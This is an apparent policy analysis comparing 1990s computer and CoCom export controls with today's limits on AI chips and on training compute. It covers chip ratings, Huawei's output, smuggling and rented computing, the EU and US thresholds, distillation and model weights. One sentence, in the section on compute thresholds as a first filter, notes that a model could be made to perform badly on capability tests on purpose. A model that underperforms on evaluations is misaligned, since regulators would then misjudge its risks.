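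Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms and smaller models have made chips a poor chokepoint, and cites DeepSeek as an example. But according to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly called the shortage of computing power its biggest constraint. DeepSeek has found many ways to save computing power and still wants more chips, which is good evidence that the savings don't replace the chips.

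### Combining weaker chips

The American rules rate chip speed by a measure called TPP. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of 15,824 and its H20 has 2,368, so it takes about 6.7 H20s to match the rating of one H100. The table compares a training cluster of 10,000 H100s with one of about 67,000 H20s, which would have the same total rating. It uses Nvidia's power figures of 700 watts for an H100 and 400 watts for an H20.

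| | 10,000 H100s | 67,000 H20s |
|---|---|---|
| Combined TPP | 158 million | 159 million |
| Power for the chips alone | 7 megawatts | 27 megawatts |
| Processor silicon | 8 square metres | 55 square metres |
| Memory bandwidth | 33,500 terabytes a second | 268,000 terabytes a second |
| Chip failures a day, at 5 per cent a year | 1.4 | 9 |

The H20 cluster uses almost four times as much electricity. Its buyer also pays for eight times the memory bandwidth, whether or not the training run needs it. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) provides the failure rate, which is a rough estimate for heavily used A100s. One broken chip can interrupt the others in a training run because they depend on one another's results.

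The larger cluster also needs more switches and cables, and its chips spend more time waiting for data. Lind and Mastanduno quote an expert who thought a Chinese company might need 3,000 or more H800s to do the work of 1,000 H100s. That estimate looks too high. The H800 is an H100 with links that run at 4/9 the speed, so even a job that only exchanged data would take just 2.25 times as long.

Companies still combine chips in this way, and it works. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of its Ascend chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's equivalent system has 72 chips. Huawei says that customers have installed more than 1,000 systems of linked Ascend 910C chips, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). IEEE ComSoc says the main drawback of such systems is the electricity they use.

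An AI chip like the H20 is easier to restrict than the office computers of 1999 were. A laboratory could then buy 41 personal computers from any dealer, and officials couldn't restrict those machines without restricting everyone's. The H20 had one maker and hardly any market outside China, and a letter to Nvidia was enough to stop its sale. Gaming cards resemble the office computers more closely. Three RTX 4090s match an H100's rating, but their links to other chips are about a fourteenth as fast as the H100's, so they are a poor choice for training a large model. Buyers can make up for slow chips by combining them only if they can get enough, which was never a problem with ordinary processors in the 1990s.

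### Few suppliers

At least half a dozen American companies made fast workstations and servers in the 1990s and sold many of them through dealers. Today Nvidia designs most AI chips and has them made by one company, TSMC of Taiwan. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, supply much of the high-bandwidth memory these chips use. ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and it is not allowed to sell the most advanced ones to China. The leading Chinese chipmaker, SMIC, can therefore fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC.

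Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's output measured by TPP is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, equal to 880,000 H100s against 23 million. The main bottleneck is memory. About half of Huawei's chips use a slower kind, and another 430,000 use high-bandwidth memory that the company had stockpiled or smuggled in. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

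Estimates of Huawei's production vary widely. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported a plan for 1.6 million dies (single pieces of silicon) in 2026. Huawei's main chips contain two dies each, so this would be enough for about 800,000 chips. McGuire's central estimate for 2025 was 400,000 chips, but Epoch AI now estimates 800,000. Nvidia produces about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, so errors of this size matter little.

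The controls don't explain the whole gap, because China's chipmakers were already behind. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* notes that SMIC reached the 7-nanometre generation of chips in 2022, about four years after TSMC. SMIC used older equipment, printing each complicated pattern in several simpler steps. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that SMIC would soon have enough capacity for Huawei's processors. If so, the limits on memory, which began only in December 2024, may now be restricting Huawei's output more than the older limits on chipmaking.

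Lewis is right that restrictions can help a foreign industry. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reported that Huawei and Cambricon were set to dominate China's market for AI servers. By October Huawei believed it was outselling Nvidia in China, although Huawei gave no figures, as Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes. The claim is plausible because Washington and Beijing had both been keeping Nvidia's chips out. Huawei has also moved the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

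But Huawei can't yet meet demand at home. It has no plans to export its AI chips on a large scale, and Inc. Russia reports that it raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 per cent because of component shortages. American companies may still lose foreign customers, as Lewis predicts, but Huawei would have to make far more chips than it can now.

The shortage also exposes a problem with applying the Stanford test to AI chips. Huawei's Ascend 950 does 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 8,000, well above the American limit of 4,800. Under the Stanford test, that limit is too low because it restricts chips slower than those China can make itself. The test made sense when a single fast computer could do the job. A large AI model needs thousands of chips, so the number China can get matters as much as the speed of the best one. An imported H20 is less than a third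 as fast as an Ascend 950 but still adds to the total. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

Having few suppliers also makes each allied government's cooperation more important. Lind and Mastanduno note that the Soviet bloc accounted for at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The United States negotiates with its partners one at a time, and Chinese companies have used the intervals between announcements to stockpile chips and equipment. So far the Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China, but it refused to stop the company from filling Chinese orders for older ones.

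### Smuggled and rented chips

Concentration helps officials until a chip is sold. After that, an AI chip is harder to follow than a 1990s server, because smugglers can carry several in a shoebox. In 2023 CNAS estimated that smugglers could bring thousands to tens of thousands of restricted chips into China each year if they tried, though its simulations ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. Lind and Mastanduno cite later press reports of $1 billion in smuggled Nvidia chips. At $40,000 each, that would be 25,000 chips, or fewer at black-market prices. That number fits the CNAS estimate and would be enough for one large cluster if a single company got them all.

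CNAS proposed a register of exported chips, with random inspections. If smugglers have taken N chips out of a total of S, each random check misses them with a probability of 1 − N/S. The number of checks needed to catch at least one missing chip with probability p is

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

If a million chips are abroad and 10,000 are missing, 229 checks give a 90 per cent chance of discovering the loss. Two rounds a year would require about 460 checks. By comparison, about 700 of the visits required by the 1998 law were overdue in 2002. The calculation assumes that there is a complete register of the chips, which does not exist yet, and that owners can't refuse an inspection.

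Chinese companies have probably obtained more computing power by renting it than by smuggling chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips as the United States tightened its limits, according to National Law Review. After the November 2026 rule on rentals, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that Nvidia might lose $44 billion to $62 billion in sales the following year (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia expected no loss because other customers were waiting.

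The forecast allows a rough estimate of how much computing is at stake. Suppose $22 billion, half of the lower figure, would have paid for chips used by Chinese customers. At $40,000 each, that is 550,000 chips. At the average speed of Nvidia's 2026 output, they would equal about 2.1 million H100s, more than twice Huawei's production for the year. Even if this estimate is twice the true number, McGuire's figures overstate China's shortage, because they count the chips that companies make but not those that Chinese customers rent. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

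The same article describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that their developers had trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. Such patterns can't show whether the developers smuggled or rented the chips.

Rented computing, which was only speculation at the 2001 Senate hearing, is easier to control than exports in one respect, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer at any time. But the owner has to know who the customer really is. The legal basis for restricting remote access is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security had earlier advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and had supported a bill to give it the power to regulate it. A company challenging the new rule could cite both facts.

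### When the limit stays put

The main speed limit has stayed at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 since October 2022, when Nvidia's standard chip was just above it. The newer B300 does 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 54,000, or 11 times the limit. A fixed limit on legal imports therefore leaves Chinese buyers further behind each year. CNAS predicted this in 2023, when performance per dollar was doubling about every two years.

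In the 1990s, home computers improved along with supercomputers and soon passed the export limits. Most consumer products are still far below the AI chip limit. For example, a laptop chip that does 40 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 320. If its speed doubled every two years, it would take almost eight years to reach the limit of 4,800.

Gaming cards are much closer to the limit, and the RTX 4090 has already exceeded it, much as the Power Mac G4 exceeded the notice level in 1999. For now this affects only expensive cards, but a card at half the limit would reach it after one more doubling in performance. The rules postpone the problem by treating gaming cards more leniently than data-centre chips, but CNAS said in its 2024 comments that regulators could never fully separate the two. If the government keeps the current limit, it will have to either restrict more and more ordinary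 cards or let people buy them by the thousand for data centres.

A widening gap in chip speed delays China only if leading models keep needing more computing power. CSIS expected the United States to have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. It argued that these totals mattered less than whether China could bring enough chips together for one leading laboratory. At the time, 100,000 chips would have matched the largest American cluster, and China could assemble that many from smuggled, modified and Chinese-made chips. CSIS thought China would no longer be able to gather enough chips this way by around 2030, when a single model might need millions.

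The rules have changed often, though the limit hasn't. Lind and Mastanduno's prediction that controls would spread fits the additions of 2023, 2024 and November 2026, but fits less well with the decision to drop the country caps and license the H200. Under CoCom, too, Washington alternated between tightening controls and granting exceptions as its relations with Moscow changed.

### Running models as well as training them

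TPP ignores memory bandwidth, which often matters more for running a model than for training it. This omission matters more as developers build models that reason at length before answering or work on tasks for hours. An H100 has 6.7 times the TPP of an H20 but only 0.84 times its memory bandwidth, so an H20 can be a poor chip for some jobs and a perfectly good one for others.

Huawei benefits from this difference. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices the Nvidia chip does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but both chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 of the Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. They would equal about 81,000 H100s by TPP and about 190,000 by memory bandwidth. Chinese laboratories still train their models mostly on Nvidia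 chips. Huawei's chips are also in short supply, since DeepSeek's order equals half of the 320,000 Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Like the MTOPS rating, TPP also leaves out software, so it overstates how well Huawei's chips perform. On paper the Ascend 910C is close to the H100, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it delivered only 60 per cent of the H100's performance. Officials added limits on memory little more than a year after introducing TPP, whereas they took more than eight years to replace MTOPS after experts met in the 1990s to discuss its faults. The main speed limit still leaves memory out.

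### Which lessons carry over

| Lesson from the computer and CoCom controls | Verdict for AI chips | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers can combine weaker machines | Transfers in part: it works, but China is short of chips | Training methods that tolerate slow links, so that gaming cards would do |
| Ordinary products overtake a fixed limit | Transfers in part: only expensive gaming cards have done so | Mid-priced cards with a TPP above 4,800 |
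| A limit is pointless if the buyer can get faster machines elsewhere | Fails: China makes faster chips, but too few | Huawei meeting Chinese demand without shortages |
| Denial builds a foreign industry | Transfers in part: Huawei is growing but remains far behind | Large Huawei exports, or Chinese memory production well above forecasts |
| Sellers lose track of what they have sold | Transfers, and renting adds to the problem | A complete chip register whose random checks find few chips missing |
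| The rating misses important kinds of performance | Transfers | A main limit that includes memory bandwidth and predicts performance on real models |
| Controls spread, and allies resist them | Transfers in part: the controls have spread, but the main suppliers still cooperate | The Netherlands, Japan or South Korea resuming restricted sales, or several years without new controls |

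## How far the record applies to training-compute thresholds

The limits on AI chips depend on how fast a chip calculates. Other AI rules depend on how many calculations a developer uses to train a model, however long they take. This total is called training compute and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The usual thresholds are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

A chip's speed multiplied by its running time gives the total number of operations it does. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 running at full speed does 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 10,000 of the faster H100s would need about a month to do 10²⁵ operations and almost ten months to do 10²⁶.

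Clustering defeated the MTOPS limits because officials rated each computer separately. Training-compute thresholds have other weaknesses, but they avoid this one because the compute total includes every machine used to train the model.

### What crossing each number triggers

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, set the first training-compute threshold in the United States. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). The European Union and two American states now have their own thresholds.

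| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What a developer above it must do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about the training, report how it protects the model, share safety-test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
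| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents; companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar duties for large developers, with 72 hours to report a serious incident | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

None of these rules forbids anyone to train a large model. In the EU, crossing the 10²⁵ threshold only creates a presumption that a model is among the most capable and poses "systemic risk", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than that, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also impose those duties on a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the leading ones.

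### Selecting developers and denying products

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that puts whoever exceeds it under more scrutiny. The licence limits of the 1990s could do more, because officials could refuse the sale. Some proposed AI treaties would go further still. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) separates "regulated" thresholds, above which training needs a licence or monitoring, from "strict" ones, above which it is prohibited. The four proposals that give numbers would ban training above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or, in two cases, 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold range.

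An outdated threshold does different damage in a reporting rule than in an export limit. If a reporting threshold is too low, the developer of a harmless model has to file notices and run tests. That may be a heavy burden for a small company, but the company can still sell its product. If the threshold is too high, regulators may overlook a risky model, though they can still act once they learn of it.

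A prohibition with too low a threshold blocks a legitimate product altogether, while one with too high a threshold lets somebody create what it was meant to prevent, which may be impossible to undo. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that once a dangerous model exists, a government could hardly prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

The computer rules of the 1990s included both notice levels and licence limits. The notices that Congress required from 1998 were used to screen sales and rarely led to a refusal. An outdated notice level usually delayed a sale by ten days, whereas an outdated licence limit could delay it for months. The case against the old licence limits therefore applies less strongly to the EU threshold.

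A compute threshold that serves as a filter can become a way to deny access if governments tie something valuable to it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on taking part in a scheme that regulates large training runs. An error in the threshold would then do much more harm than creating unnecessary paperwork.

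### How quickly the compute needed falls

Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the amount needed falls by a factor of k each year, a tenfold fall takes

t = 1 / log₁₀ k

years. Barnett cites estimates of k from 3 to 60. The table also shows a rate of 6, and how much compute it would take after three years to match a model that originally needed 10²⁶ FLOP.

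| Yearly reduction | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed after three years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

Even at the slowest rate, in about two years, training a model as capable as one that had just crossed the US threshold would take less compute than the EU threshold.

The fastest rate is hard to believe over three years, because it would mean that a single A100 could then reproduce a 10²⁶ model in under three weeks. A rate of 60 may describe a short period or a particular skill, but it can't have held generally for long. Heim and Koessler found only a few studies of the question, and no agreement on which performance test to use or when in training to apply it. Some of the spread in the estimates may come from researchers measuring different things.

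A growing number of developers can afford large training runs. By Heim and Koessler's figures, the compute used for leading models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and the amount of compute a dollar buys doubled about every two years. In July 2024 they knew of no model officially reported above 10²⁶ operations and of only a handful above 10²⁵. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10²⁶ and 165 above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028.

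Regulators therefore face the same conflict as with the old computer limits. They have to lower the threshold to keep catching models of a given capability, but raise it to keep the list of covered models short. Heim and Koessler call this a possible dilemma, but think the threshold need not fall as fast as methods improve. For example, a model of the same capability will do less harm if hospitals, banks and software companies get better at defending themselves.

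The squeeze mostly makes more work for regulators and developers under a reporting rule, but it could defeat a prohibition. The strictest of the four treaty proposals would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and start regulating clusters at 16 H100s. A cluster just under that size, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, does roughly 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year. If a dangerous model needs 10²⁴ FLOP today, a fivefold improvement in methods would let an unregulated cluster train it in about a year. That improvement would take about 18 months if methods become 3 times more efficient each year, 11 months if 6 times and 5 months if 60 times.

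Lowering the threshold wouldn't help unless inspectors could also find much smaller clusters. Barnett's plan, which builds on this proposal, would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training. The computer rules of the 1990s were never meant to stop programmers in the United States from writing better software.

### What the count leaves out

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns from an enormous collection of text. Later stages, often called fine-tuning, teach it to follow instructions or do particular kinds of work. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining. Yet improvements made after pretraining could add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

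They would still count only pretraining, because companies fine-tune the same model many times and would have to recalculate the total each time. The explanatory text of the EU AI Act instead includes fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data. California's law also counts later training.

The broader count, which includes compute used after pretraining, now looks safer. Caputo reported in January 2025 that leading companies had been disappointed by their latest pretraining runs and were turning to "reasoning" systems, which work through a problem at length before answering. Others disputed that pretraining had stalled. But if more of the improvement comes from later stages, a count that stops at pretraining will miss more of it.

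A broad count of training compute is difficult when several companies work on one model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, another company could use up to 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold for an entire new model, to change it without becoming a provider. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission says it will still look at individual cases.

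Developers can also improve results after training by having the model do more computation on each question, such as reasoning for longer or producing many answers and choosing the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ with enough of this extra computation. These numbers are illustrative, not experimental results, but the EU and former US thresholds don't count computation at the time of use, as Ansari points out.

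Letting a trained model think for longer raises a problem similar to that of computers upgraded after delivery, whose official ratings no longer described them. But an extra processor board was a single purchase, whereas longer thinking takes more chip time for every question. Barnett notes that very heavy use of this kind may be possible only on large clusters, which are easier to monitor.

Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model trains on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, is harder to account for. If training the teacher took 10²⁶ FLOP and training the student took 10²⁴, the student's own training falls below every general threshold in the table of rules. The EU count may include the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs, but it doesn't clearly include the compute used to train the teacher.

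Distillation can't completely hide a new capability, because somebody has to train the teacher model first, and that model may well have crossed a compute threshold. Regulators could then know roughly what the student model might do, but they may not know that it exists, who owns it, or whether its developer kept the teacher's safeguards.

The count also depends on what developers report. An official could check a computer's MTOPS rating from its design, but a training total describes what happened inside a data centre over several months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical check on these figures. Heim and Koessler expect cloud companies to be able to confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model. That would help less with developers who own their data centres.

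### A first filter

Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. Compute is related to how accurately a model predicts text, accuracy is related to what the model can do, and capability is related to risk, but each link is loose. They argue that compute is still a good first filter. Regulators should use it to decide which models they need to be told about and test, then use the test results to decide which safeguards are necessary.

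Training compute has practical advantages for this purpose. A developer can estimate it before training begins. With a given method, a developer who cuts compute to avoid the rules gets a less capable model. A compute threshold also spares small firms, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing costs about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶, though they admit that the chip rental price they assume is optimistic.

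Tests of what a model can do are closer to the real concern, but nobody can run them before the model exists. The tests also can't easily prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and a developer could deliberately make it perform badly on them.

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) calls the thresholds "shortsighted", arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is changing too fast for a fixed number to work. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years, and many larger models did worse.

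This evidence is weaker than it looks because the number of parameters, which are the values a model stores, measures the model's size rather than its training compute. A small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a large one trained on less. Hooker's wider point, that better data and methods can replace compute, doesn't depend on the leaderboard, and the efficiency estimates support it.

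She also objects that no government has explained why it set its threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. GAO had the same complaint about 2,000 MTOPS and 0.75 WT. The separate US threshold for biology models, 10²³, illustrates the problem. At least one model exceeded it by a factor of six without seeming much more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also have avoided the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data, since the order covered only models trained "primarily" on biological data.

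Some of Hooker's objections matter less if the threshold only selects models for testing. She points out that two models can have the same training compute although only one has had safety training. That would be a serious fault in a rule that decided which models the public may use, but it is a minor one when the rule only decides which models to test, because the tests should reveal the difference. Heim and Koessler say that Hooker overlooks this use of thresholds, and on this point their argument is stronger.

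The case for training-compute thresholds is weaker for dangerous models that never reach them. Nobody has to test those models, so a regulator may not find out how many the threshold has missed. The European Commission can designate smaller models, but that helps only if somebody alerts it to them.

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that moves. Regulators would combine several measures into a risk index and examine the top 5 to 10 per cent of models each year. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a guide for policymakers from Cohere, the AI company whose research laboratory she then headed, also recommends thresholds that move. Cohere develops models, so it has a stake in these rules.

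The moving threshold that the computer industry proposed in 1990 would have followed the market whether or not the danger had changed. This is less of a problem for an AI threshold used only as a filter, since no developer loses a product because its model is in the top tenth by training compute. But with a moving threshold, a developer couldn't be sure before training whether its model would be covered, and knowing this in advance is one of the main advantages of counting compute.

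### Who can change the number

The experience of the 1990s suggests that a regulator needs to be able to change a threshold quickly. Executive Order 14110 let the commerce secretary change its threshold at any time. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers given to it by law. The European Parliament and the member governments then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. Congress imposed a similar wait, of 180 days and later 60, on increases in the notice level for computers.

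So far the waiting period has made no difference, because the Commission has been slow to decide. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the Commission would brief governments that September. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change. Ansari's table of September 2026 lists the threshold as 10²⁵. American officials had put off reviews of the computer limits in the same way.

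The Commission also has to decide what the threshold should track. Under the Act, it must consider both better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because smaller training runs can then produce capable models. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because more companies can then afford to cross it. Heim and Koessler think the Act supports raising the threshold overall, because it defines the models of concern by comparison with the most advanced ones of the day.

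One proposal is to raise the threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶. Under the forecast for the end of 2028, this would only reduce the number of models covered from 165 to 81. It would ease the burden on the Commission and some developers for a while, but it could exclude models that better methods had made highly capable.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that a panel of experts should meet regularly to revise such limits. California has a modest version of this. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a covered model, but only the legislature can change it. This process is slower than the European one. Delays will probably harm AI companies less than they harmed computer exporters, because the AI companies can keep releasing models while they wait.

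### Model weights and encryption software

Besides capping chip exports, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 used a training-compute threshold to restrict exports of model weights. If a model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and its developer kept the weights private, the rule banned exporting them to American adversaries. The government never enforced the rule, so nobody knows how well the restriction would have worked.

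The nearest precedent is the limit on encryption software, because model weights are also a file and a copy works as well as the original. Barnett puts the weights of the leading openly published models at about one terabyte. That would fill about 700,000 of the floppy disks that once carried encryption programs, but today it fits on one small drive and takes little more than two hours to send over a fast office connection. An export rule can't bring back a copy that has left the country.

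The weights of a leading AI model are harder to produce than encryption software was. A strong cipher took little work to program, so foreign companies could write their own encryption without American software. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to produce a leading model, and the export limits on chips make that harder in China. A limit on weights therefore protects something that a foreign rival can't easily make at home.

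The commercial incentives differ too. American software companies fought the key-length limits because they wanted to sell copies of their programs abroad. A company with a private model usually sells answers from it and keeps the weights secret, since anyone who had them could become a competitor. An export rule therefore adds most when the company wants to put the model in a foreign data centre, or would otherwise spend too little on security against spies.

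Openly published models are the counterpart of PGP. The 2025 rule did not restrict them, much as the encryption rule of January 2000 freed most published source code. American courts had by then suggested that source code can be speech, but it is a separate question whether model weights, which are numbers that nobody can read, deserve the same protection. If anyone publishes a model as good as the private ones, limiting exports of the private weights achieves very little.

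A stolen model also takes much less computing power to run than to train. A few chips can be enough, according to Barnett, although serving millions of customers would take many more. A single leak could thus give a foreign laboratory a model it didn't have the chips to train. Strong encryption spread in the same way, but an ordinary personal computer was enough to use it.

The cost of training limits who can reach a given level of capability only for a time. Suppose reaching that level takes $70 million of computing today, training methods become three times as efficient each year, and the price of computing halves every 2.1 years. After three years, the same result would cost slightly less than $1 million. If methods became 60 times as efficient each year, the cost would fall that far in about one year. Many laboratories could then train an equivalent model themselves, as foreign programmers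 could write their own ciphers in the 1990s. The newest models would still be out of these laboratories' reach.
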